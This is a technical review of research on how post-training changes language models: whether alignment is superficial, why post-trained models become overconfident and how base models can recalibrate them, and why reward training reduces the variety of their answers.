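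"Superficial" here means "achievable in the last layer", and such a change can still be large. The matrix in the 7-billion-parameter model contains about 131 million numbers, enough to store much more than style. The 58% is therefore the share of the mathematics gain that can be achieved in the last layer, and it doesn't show that this share is style.

### A few tokens can decide the answer

In the bakery problem, one digit made the difference between a right and a wrong answer, but a count of shifted tokens gives that digit the same weight as "Great". To find out how much the changed tokens matter, researchers have to swap them and measure how the score changes.

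*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with different RLVR recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. The team first measured how far each version's next-token probabilities were from the base model's, using a symmetric relative of KL divergence. The distance was close to zero at over 98% of positions for SimpleRL and over 83% for DAPO.

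The team then had the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, but let the RLVR model choose the token wherever the two models' probabilities differed strongly. Without substitutions, the base model solved about 8% of the problems. Substituting about 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the text, raised this to 25%, the SimpleRL model's accuracy. In the reverse experiment, substituting 29 tokens from the base model lowered the SimpleRL model's accuracy to 8%. DAPO training improved accuracy more, to 44%, and matching that took about 280 substituted tokens, or 7.8% of the text.

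Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, but swapping them changed the direction of the solution. So a small share of shifted tokens doesn't show that post-training had a small effect, even if those tokens look stylistic. However, the experiment is also evidence of the base model's ability, since the base model wrote over 90% of each successful solution.

Where the two models diverged, RLVR mostly reordered tokens that were already probable. The new first choice had been among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. This depends on the training method, though. *Rebellious Student* (2026) presents a form of RLVR designed to find solutions unlike the model's usual ones. Under this method, tokens with a base probability below 0.1% became the first choice over ten times as often as under the comparison methods.

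### Reasoning models shift more

Lin and colleagues studied chat models that answered in a few hundred words. Reasoning models write long passages of working before they answer, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, found that their differences from other models don't fade in the same way over a response. They took solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and counted the positions where a smaller model's first choice was a different token. With the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B as the smaller model, the share of these positions fell to about 20% early in the response, then rose again and stayed near 30%. The share fell and stayed low when they compared an ordinary instruction-tuned model with its base.

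The mismatch rate was about 40% at the beginnings of sentences and dropped to about 15% within a few tokens. Typical mismatches were "Wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". A reasoning model seems to choose a new direction at each sentence, while a chat model makes most of these choices at the start of the response.

The reasoning model has about 20 times as many parameters as the base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. Size alone can't explain the result, though, since a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed closely with the large one throughout. Li and colleagues count every changed first choice, and by that count Llama 2's chat version already differed from its base at 22% of positions. The 30% here is only somewhat higher, and the bigger difference is that the mismatch persists.

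The type of training may matter more than reasoning itself. DeepSeek made this model with SFT on solutions written by a larger reasoning model, R1. *Sparse but Critical* compared SFT and RLVR on the same 32-billion-parameter base model and found that SFT changed far more positions, and did so throughout the response. This makes sense because SFT trains the model to reproduce text from another source, while RLVR reinforces text the model wrote itself. Training can therefore change many more token choices in one model than in another with similar skills.

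### From style to information

Token counts can't show whether post-training teaches anything new, so other critics have looked at what happens as the training data grows. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on up to 7,500 GSM8K problems and sorted its remaining mistakes by type. Formatting mistakes mostly stopped declining after 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes continued to fall. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b). If b were 5, each doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15.

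They also taught the model about 100 news events that happened after its pretraining. After this training, the base model answered 65% of direct questions about the events and 37% of questions that required a further step. A copy that had first practised multi-step questions on older facts reached 81% and 55%. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". The news experiment contradicts a literal reading of the hypothesis, since some knowledge plainly came from fine-tuning. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because accuracy on a single attempt also rises when a model becomes more reliable at something it could already do.

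Part of the trouble is that "knowledge", "capability" and "format" had no agreed definitions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a single quantity, the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a given score:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : program P, given the weights θ, scores at least δ on task T }.

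The program's length includes any prompt, compressed training examples or weight changes it contains, but not standard software libraries. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it. LIMA's 1,000 examples, Lin and colleagues' prompt and small weight updates can therefore all be compared by their length in bits.

By this measure, a short program is enough to make a pretrained model perform well. The researchers used Olmo 3 checkpoints from before midtraining, which excludes most of the assistant-style data used to train the later base model. With a program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, the 32-billion-parameter version reached 72.2% on GSM8K. It reached 78.4% with a program of 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

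Post-training made the required programs far shorter. Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, but afterwards, going beyond about one kilobyte made little difference. The researchers interpret this as post-training bringing out what the model had already learned, though they note that the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

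Their results for a smaller model, SmolLM3, fit that interpretation less well. No program they tried, even at 6.2 gigabytes, got the pretrained checkpoint above 58.4% on GSM8K, while the post-trained checkpoint reached 82.8%. A better program might exist, since the method can show that a given program length is sufficient but not that it is necessary. Until someone finds one, the gap is evidence that post-training supplied something that was not easily accessible before.

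Vergara-Browne and colleagues also answer earlier critics. Their definition includes a target score, so it fits the steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found, since a higher score may need a longer program. Chen and colleagues call only last-layer changes superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason for this restriction, and found that training the last layer gave neither short programs nor high scores. But their definition makes the hypothesis a matter of degree, and they don't say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for it to hold.

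The definition also ignores how long the program runs. A few kilobytes of code could start a month of reinforcement learning on problems that the model writes and checks itself, and still count as a short program. The evidence therefore best supports the hypothesis as a claim about information. Turning a pretrained model into a competent assistant can take surprisingly few bits, and for chat models of the Llama 2 generation, much of the visible change was in style. The evidence gives much weaker support to the claim that post-training adds no abilities, because a model can gain abilities through long computation as well as from new data.

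## Why does post-training make a model's confidence less reliable?

Two checkpoints can choose the same answer but assign it different probabilities. A probability is useful only if it matches how often answers given that probability are right. On short factual questions, base models usually come close to this, while their post-trained versions are usually overconfident. The leading explanation is that pretraining penalizes misplaced confidence and training for reward does not. This explanation is incomplete, because supervised fine-tuning sometimes makes confidence less reliable too, and the confidence a model states in words can become more accurate while its token probabilities become less so.

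### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into groups of similar confidence, usually ten, and compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |,

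where n_b is the number of answers in group b. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 24 are right. The accuracy is 0.7 in the first group and 0.6 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 · |0.7 − 0.9| + 0.4 · |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.12. The whole error comes from the answers at 0.9, which are overconfident.

ECE can be zero even when a model's confidence is useless for picking out wrong answers. This would happen if the model gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.66, its overall accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note this weakness in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, and add that ECE also depends on how researchers draw the groups. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and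 0 for a wrong one. A low Brier score requires confidence that matches the model's accuracy and separates right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the model's confidence. They might use:

- the probability of the answer's letter in a multiple-choice test, or the average probability of all the tokens in a written answer
- the share of repeated samples that give the same answer
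- P(True), the probability of "true" when the prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct
- a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "80%" or "fairly high"

One model can do well on some of these and badly on others, so ECE figures from different studies are rarely comparable.

### The early picture: one number might fix it

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) studied Anthropic's base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, even on hard tests. This depended on the format, since replacing an option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse.

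In what they call a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF. It looked badly overconfident, but sampling at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. At that temperature, probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 become 0.80 and 0.20. Changing the temperature doesn't change which answer the model ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. If one setting works everywhere, RLHF has mostly exaggerated the model's preferences by a constant factor. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that temperature can't fix.

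OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the problem widely known. It plotted GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and showed that calibration was worse after post-training than before. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI tried, so post-training had changed how confident the model was without changing how often it was right.

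### Why predicting text produces calibrated answers

Confidence is easier to measure on multiple-choice tests because the whole answer is one token. Asked an open question, such as what the capital of Australia is, a model may write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra", and no single token probability covers all three. Pretraining only rewards predicting tokens, so it isn't obvious that a model's confidence in an answer's meaning should be calibrated.

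In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure this confidence by sampling. They prompt a model with five worked examples and a question, draw 50 responses at temperature 1, and group the responses by meaning, using another language model where necessary. The model's semantic confidence is the largest group's share of the responses. If 35 of the 50 responses give Canberra in some form, the semantic confidence is 0.7. The model counts as right if the largest group has the correct answer.

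Their explanation for why base models do well here starts from the training loss. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a certain set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. A simple correction would lower its loss. Whenever the confidence c is 0.7, it multiplies the probability of every response in the largest group by a constant and rescales the total to 1:

new p(response) ∝ p(response) · e^τ(c) for responses in the largest group, and p(response) for all others.

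A factor of 0.64 lowers the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6. The part of the loss that depends on the answer's meaning then falls from −(0.6 · ln 0.7 + 0.4 · ln 0.3) = 0.696 to −(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.4 · ln 0.4) = 0.673, while the part that depends on wording stays the same. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no correction of this kind, for any choice of τ, can lower its loss.

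So a base model should be calibrated if pretraining has already found all such corrections, which is plausible only for corrections that are easy to learn. Making Canberra-type answers less likely is complicated because it means adjusting the very first token. To do that, the model has to estimate the distribution of its own answers before it has written anything, though it can do this without identifying the right answer.

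Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with such estimates needs only a small extra computation to make the correction. They assume that pretraining will find this computation, and theorems about simpler cases support the assumption. The argument also requires questions that resemble the training text, so they would not expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions make the training text unreliable.

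### Why training for reward removes the guarantee

A model may face a set of questions it can't tell apart, where answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. If it gives A with probability p, its average prediction loss is −(0.7 · ln p + 0.3 · ln(1 − p)), which is lowest at p = 0.7. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. A model that maximizes reward therefore gives A every time, so its semantic confidence is 1 while its accuracy is 0.7.

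The KL penalty in RLHF weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If the model starts with a calibrated probability of 0.7 for A, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.4/β). This raises the probability of A to 0.86 when β = 0.4 and to 0.99 when β = 0.1. The same pressure can also make a model's writing less varied.

SFT uses the prediction loss, so the theory covers it. DPO and both kinds of reinforcement learning use other objectives, so the theory doesn't guarantee calibration for them. Nor does it predict miscalibration, and Nakkiran and colleagues say explicitly that a model trained in these ways could still be calibrated.

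Post-training may also reward confidence directly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models tend to give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. A language model trained against such a reward model would learn to sound confident even where hedging would have been more accurate.

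### Results by model and answer style

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on open-weight models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two trivia sets, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two mathematics sets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct. The models had to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, after writing out their reasoning step by step (a chain of thought).

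| Model | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | well calibrated | well calibrated | underconfident |
| Instruct | often overconfident | often overconfident | underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. More accurate base models weren't generally better calibrated. A weak base model gets more questions wrong, but its sampled answers differ more often on those questions.

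Chain of thought harmed calibration even in base models, which have no post-training. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 samples. For example, if 30 of the 50 samples agree, the model's confidence is 60%. If such answers are right nearly every time, the model is underconfident by about 40 percentage points.

The theory predicts poor calibration with chain of thought because the model usually can't tell what its final answer will be before it starts reasoning. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's 50 final answers would be distributed. The more accurately an add-on could predict this distribution for an answer style, the better calibrated the model was in that style. With chain of thought, the add-ons predicted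 poorly and the models were poorly calibrated. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, although it covers one model family and one dataset.

Reasoning models may be miscalibrated because their developers train them for reward, because they answer after a long chain of thought, or both. In these tests, the two sometimes had opposite effects on calibration, so comparing a base model's direct answers with an assistant's reasoned ones would not isolate the effect of post-training.

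### Is the chat template to blame?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families to find out how much of the difference comes from the format. They ran each assistant on MMLU with and without its template and measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the four answer letters.

| Pair | Base | Assistant, no template | Assistant, with template |
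|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Switching from base to post-trained weights raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 on average, and adding the template raised it by another 0.027, about a sixth of the total increase. The effect of the weights varied widely between models. The larger Llama assistant was still better calibrated than most of the other assistants by a wide margin, while the smaller Gemma assistant's error was about seven times its base model's. In each family, the larger assistant had the smaller error. Post-training recipes evidently have quite different effects on confidence.

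### Which stage does the damage?

The theory suggests that SFT should harm calibration less than DPO or reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B and the SFT and DPO checkpoints that an outside project, Zephyr, trained from it. The base and SFT checkpoints were fairly well calibrated, and the DPO checkpoint was much worse. None of these checkpoints was trained with reinforcement learning, so the evidence on that method comes from finished assistants whose developers had also used other methods.

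Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on two instruction sets, Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They measured calibration on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia sentences and on MMLU. Instruction tuning made calibration worse, more so with Alpaca than with OpenAssistant, and each further pass through the data made it worse still. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca-trained model hardly changed its calibration.

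The RLHF result is weak evidence against the later work. Zhu and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights during RLHF, and their SFT experiments showed that this technique limits the damage to calibration. They also started from a model that was already overconfident. The SFT finding is harder to dismiss, but it is compatible with the theory. A low loss on the fine-tuning data guarantees nothing about other kinds of questions. Repeated passes through a small dataset can also lower the training loss while raising the loss on new text. Nakkiran and colleagues say this is why image classifiers, whose developers often train them past that point, tend to be overconfident while language models are not.

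Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the best stage-by-stage figures for a modern recipe in *BaseCal*. They tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on TriviaQA and measured confidence in three ways. The last column shows semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated samples disagree in meaning and which they rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| OLMo 2 checkpoint | Average token probability | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy |
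|---|---|---|---|
| after SFT | 0.163 | 0.300 | 0.258 |
| after DPO | 0.196 | 0.227 | 0.197 |
| after RLVR | 0.212 | 0.205 | 0.191 |

When confidence is measured by token probability, the ECE rises at every stage, and the base model's ECE was lower than those after SFT, DPO and RLVR. SFT may well have contributed the most. The base model's ECE was 0.027 when it scored the final assistant's answers. If its error on its own answers is similar, most of the increase to 0.212 had happened by the end of SFT. By this measure, Zhu and colleagues were right to suspect instruction tuning, though DPO and RLVR raised the ECE further.

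The other two columns improve from stage to stage. Tan and colleagues attribute the improvement in stated confidence to better instruction-following, since a model has to understand the request for a confidence score before it can give a sensible one. The improvement in semantic entropy seems at odds with the Zephyr result, where another sampling-based measure became worse after DPO. Entropy isn't a probability of being right, even after rescaling, so its ECE is hard to interpret, but not every form of confidence becomes less reliable at every stage.

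Average token probability is also flawed, because it mixes confidence in the facts with confidence in the phrasing. Suppose an assistant writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with probabilities of 0.98 for each of the first five words and 0.5 for "Sydney". The average is 0.90, even though the model gave only 0.5 to the word that makes the claim false. Training that makes a model's phrasing more predictable will raise this average even if its confidence in the facts stays the same, which could explain some of the increase after SFT.

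### Using the base model as a reference

If the base model is better calibrated, it can score the assistant's answers. In the simplest version of BaseCal, the assistant answers as usual. The base model then reads the question and the answer, and the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens replaces the assistant's own confidence:

confidence = (1/T) · Σ P_base(token t | question, earlier tokens of the answer),

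where T is the number of tokens. The answer itself doesn't change, and the method needs no labels that say which answers are right.

Running a second model takes a lot of compute, so Tan and colleagues also trained a linear map from the assistant's final-layer activations to the base model's. The base model's output layer then turns the mapped activations into probabilities. For comparison, they fitted a temperature to labeled answers, the standard fix when labels are available.

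| Assistant | Questions | Own probabilities | Base model's score | Linear map | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| OLMo 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
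| OLMo 2 7B | Natural Questions | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

On TriviaQA, using the base model's score removes most of the ECE, and nearly all of it for Llama and OLMo. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it removes only about half, and the remaining ECE of 0.25 is still too high for the score to be reliable. Semantic calibration theory doesn't guarantee a larger reduction, because it concerns a base model's confidence in answers it samples itself. Here the base model is scoring another model's answer, and the average again includes all the easy words.

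Fitting a temperature to labels gave better expected calibration error (ECE) on both datasets for nearly every model, but the fitted temperature didn't transfer between datasets. For Llama, using a temperature from one dataset on another raised ECE by 0.089 on average, while the linear map worked as well on new datasets as on familiar ones. This is evidence against the hope, expressed in 2022, that a single temperature would work for every task.

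*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) fits a temperature without labels by choosing the one that brings the assistant's probabilities over a fixed set of options closest to the base model's, as measured by KL divergence. But the two models often prefer different options. In the median pair, they disagreed on 29% of questions in MedMCQA, a medical exam set, and on 47% in MathQA. If the assistant gives option B a probability of 0.95 and the base model prefers A, a temperature can only flatten the assistant's probabilities, not reorder them. Enough such questions would leave the assistant underconfident.

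An earlier method, DACA, therefore ignored questions on which the models disagreed. SupportCal keeps them but gives them less weight. The weight is high if the base model assigns nearly as much probability to the assistant's choice as to its own, and if other base models of similar size do too. On MedMCQA, SupportCal reduced the average ECE across 12 assistants from 0.319 to 0.051, compared with 0.067 for DACA. On MathQA, it reduced the average across seven assistants from 0.264 to 0.057, compared with 0.078 for DACA. Most of the benefit thus comes from using the base model, and the weighting adds a little more. SupportCal works only where the possible answers are fixed in advance.

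Both repairs treat the base model as a standard, which makes sense only where it is roughly as capable as the assistant. If post-training has taught the assistant to solve a kind of problem, the base model's low confidence in an answer no longer reflects how likely the assistant is to be right.

### Confidence in words

Most people who use an assistant see its confidence in words like "definitely" or "I think", and sometimes as a percentage, but never see its token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore argue that researchers should test stated confidence separately.

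Some earlier studies found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in post-trained models, but newer results are mixed. For the Llama assistant on Natural Questions, Tan and colleagues report an ECE of 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.45 for token probabilities. On TriviaQA, the two were nearly equal. In Luo and colleagues' tests, stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probabilities, with an average ECE of 0.383 compared with 0.319 on MedMCQA, and 0.522 compared with 0.264 on MathQA.

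Base models are a poor standard for judging the confidence that assistants state in words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options of an MMLU question separately and asked for a percentage confidence that it was correct. The ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52 for the base models and from 0.41 to 0.71 for the assistants in their chat templates. The assistant was worse in every pair, but most of the base models were already poorly calibrated. With P(True) on the same options, the base models' ECE was only 0.02 to 0.19. Pretraining gives a model little practice at describing its own probabilities, so a base model can have well-calibrated probabilities and still write badly calibrated percentages.

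### More confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the chat template to place each MMLU option in the user's turn and, separately, in the assistant's turn, then asked the six assistants how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was higher when the option was in the assistant's turn, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases such as "somewhat high". The increases for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were 8, 11 and 22 points.

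Exactly one of the four options is correct, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the user's turn, and to between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn. Anyone who can edit the conversation can therefore easily reduce overconfidence by moving an answer to the user's turn before asking about it, though a lot remains.

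Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users, can't explain why the models are more confident in answers in their own turn, because it would predict more confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. But the researchers inserted all four options, so the models had not produced most of these answers. The effect comes from where the answer appears, and perhaps partly from the wording, since the percentage question used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

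This experiment had no base-model condition, so it doesn't show that post-training created the bias. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that base models were worse at judging answers they had sampled themselves than answers people had written. They suggested that this happens because a model tends to sample answers to which it assigns relatively high probability, even when those answers are wrong. This explanation doesn't depend on conversational turns. Post-training adds markers that label some text as the assistant's, which could make the existing problem worse.

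### Is the information lost or only masked?

The base model can score answers successfully, but that confidence comes from a different network, so it doesn't settle whether the assistant has lost anything. Methods that repair the assistant's confidence using only what the assistant computes give better evidence.

On TriviaQA, temperature scaling was enough to repair the assistants' confidence. Fitting a temperature to labels lowered the Llama assistant's Brier score from 0.209 to 0.170, slightly better than the base model's 0.172. Both repairs left a small ECE, so the similar Brier scores mean that the assistant's own probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the base model's did. Qwen and OLMo also had similar scores under the two repairs. In these cases, post-training changed the scale of the confidence but preserved its information about which answers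 were right.

On MMLU, by contrast, the fitted temperature brought the Llama assistant's Brier score only to 0.202, while the base model's score reached 0.147. The assistant's output probabilities had become less informative, which no temperature could fix. But the linear map, which uses the assistant's final-layer activations, reached 0.150, so the information missing from the output was still present in those activations. The other two assistants showed the same pattern.

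Tan and colleagues conclude that calibration information is "not entirely lost" in post-training, but their data on short factual questions support the stronger claim that most of it survives. They didn't test long answers or multi-step reasoning, where even base models are poorly calibrated. No one outside the largest developers knows whether the result holds for those developers' models, which may have had far more reinforcement learning than the model whose calibration Kadavath and colleagues repaired in 2022. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

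## Why do post-trained models give less varied and less human-like answers?

Training for reward makes post-trained models overconfident, and it also makes their answers more alike. If one answer earns slightly more reward than another, training shifts probability towards it, so it appears more and more often in repeated samples. But in the best-documented model family, most of the loss of variety happens during supervised fine-tuning, before any training for reward, probably because the example responses are so similar to each other. Some of the lost variety was error, but losing the rest matters to people who want new ideas from a model and to researchers who use models as stand-ins for human participants.

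### Counting different answers

To measure variety, researchers draw several answers to the same prompt and compare them. Karouzos and colleagues use three main measures:

- **Distinct word sequences.** This counts the different runs of one to five tokens in the answers. For runs of a given length, the score is U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T)), where U is the number of different runs, T the total number of runs and V the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different runs that random draws would produce, which corrects for the length of the answers.
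- **Embedding distance.** A separate network turns each answer into a vector, called an embedding, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs of answers. It is 0 when every answer means the same.
- **Vendi score.** This gives an effective number of different answers. Researchers put the cosine similarities of K answers in a K × K matrix, divide it by K and compute its eigenvalues λ. The score is exp(−Σ λ · ln λ), which is 1 for identical answers and K for completely unrelated ones.

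Suppose a model recommends a holiday destination 16 times, choosing Lisbon 12 times and Oslo four times, and the embeddings treat the two cities as unrelated and all answers about one city as identical. Then 48 of the 120 pairs of answers differ, so the embedding distance is 0.4. The eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, which give a Vendi score of 1.75. The score is below 2 because the model chooses Lisbon more often than Oslo. If the model praises Lisbon in 12 different ways, the first measure rises, but the embedding distance and Vendi score stay the same.

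The embedding distance and the Vendi score come from the same similarities, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. A larger problem is that all three measures ignore quality, so a model that answers half its questions with unrelated nonsense will score as highly varied.

### The distribution that reward training aims at

A little algebra shows which distribution maximizes the RLHF objective of reward minus a KL penalty weighted by β. Writing π for the model in training and "base" for the model it starts from,

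average reward − β · KL(π ‖ base) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ target),

target(y) = base(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where R(y) is the reward for answer y and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The term β · ln Z doesn't depend on π, and the last term is smallest when π equals the target. Perfect training therefore reproduces the base model's distribution, tilted towards answers with high reward.

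In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as updating beliefs, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They point out that maximizing reward without the penalty turns the model into a degenerate distribution that has lost its variety.

The tilt is exponential, so it can be severe even with the penalty. Take two answers that the base model finds equally likely, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.2. The better answer becomes e^(1/0.2), or about 148, times as likely as the other, and gets 99.3% of the probability. With a gap of 0.1, it would get only 62%. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate that at β = 0.001, a common setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times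 as likely. A small and perhaps accidental difference in the reward model's scores would then practically eliminate every alternative.

Their analysis, published at ICLR 2026, also covers answers with equal rewards. This is the usual case in RLVR, where every correct answer earns a reward of 1. The target distribution gives wrong answers less probability than the base model does, but two correct answers keep the ratio they had in the base model, whatever the value of β, because their exponential factors cancel. If the base model writes the textbook solution 15 times as often as an unusual one, the textbook solution is also 15 times as likely under the target.

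When the rarer answer has the higher reward, β determines which answer the target makes more likely. In one of the paper's examples, the base model gives 1.7% probability to an answer with reward 0.75 and 0.26% to an answer with reward 1. The target favors the more common answer when β is above about 0.13 and the higher-reward answer when β is lower. The two are equally likely only at that value, so tuning β is a poor way to keep both.

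GX-Chen and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write 1 or 2 at random, rewarding both equally. With the standard method, all but one run ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. This is more extreme than the formula requires, since the target keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s. The training process itself probably adds to the collapse, because answers the model samples more often also get more reinforcement.

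*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. Its remedy divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues instead give good but rare answers a bonus that exactly offsets their lower starting probability. With this bonus, many of their runs produced 1s and 2s about equally often. On open-ended chat requests, one version of the method averaged 4.62 distinct answers, compared with 3.96 for a standard algorithm, and a reward model not used in training also scored its answers higher. The embedding distance didn't improve, so the gain in variety depends on how variety is measured.

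### Raters who prefer the familiar

Equal rewards would at least preserve the base model's variety among good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human preferences don't allow even that, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

R(y) = true quality + α · ln base(y) + noise,

where a positive α means that raters reward an answer for being typical. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public dataset in which raters had scored both responses as equally correct, and checked whether the more typical response got the higher rating for helpfulness. It tended to. The estimate of α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B's base model measured typicality and 0.65 with another base model, GLM 4.5.

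If this reward goes into the formula for the target, then among answers of equal quality

target(y) ∝ base(y)^(1 + α/β).

An exponent above 1 has the same effect as a lower sampling temperature. If α is three times β, the exponent is 4, and two equally good jokes with base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 end up at 0.84 and 0.16. The raters' mild preference therefore shifts probability toward the joke that was already more likely, and the penalty meant to keep the model close to its base does not undo the shift.

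The estimates of α are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. They are based on the average log-probability per token and one dataset's rating scale, so they can't be used directly in the formula with a developer's β. The more typical of two equally correct responses may also be easier to follow, so part of the apparent bias towards familiar text could be a reasonable judgment of helpfulness.

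The paper's remedy needs no training. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did and, in the comparison with a base model, recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. When Zhang and colleagues asked directly for the name of a US state, the answers were mostly a few states such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to give probabilities too, its probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Much of the base model's variety evidently survives post-training, but ordinary requests don't bring it out.

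### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

To find out which training stages reduce variety in practice, Karouzos and colleagues measured 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. They used 15 tasks in summarization, code, reasoning, instruction-following, story writing and contested questions. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and every model answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers removed Think's written reasoning before measuring, so the figures describe its final answers.

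The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the 15 tasks.

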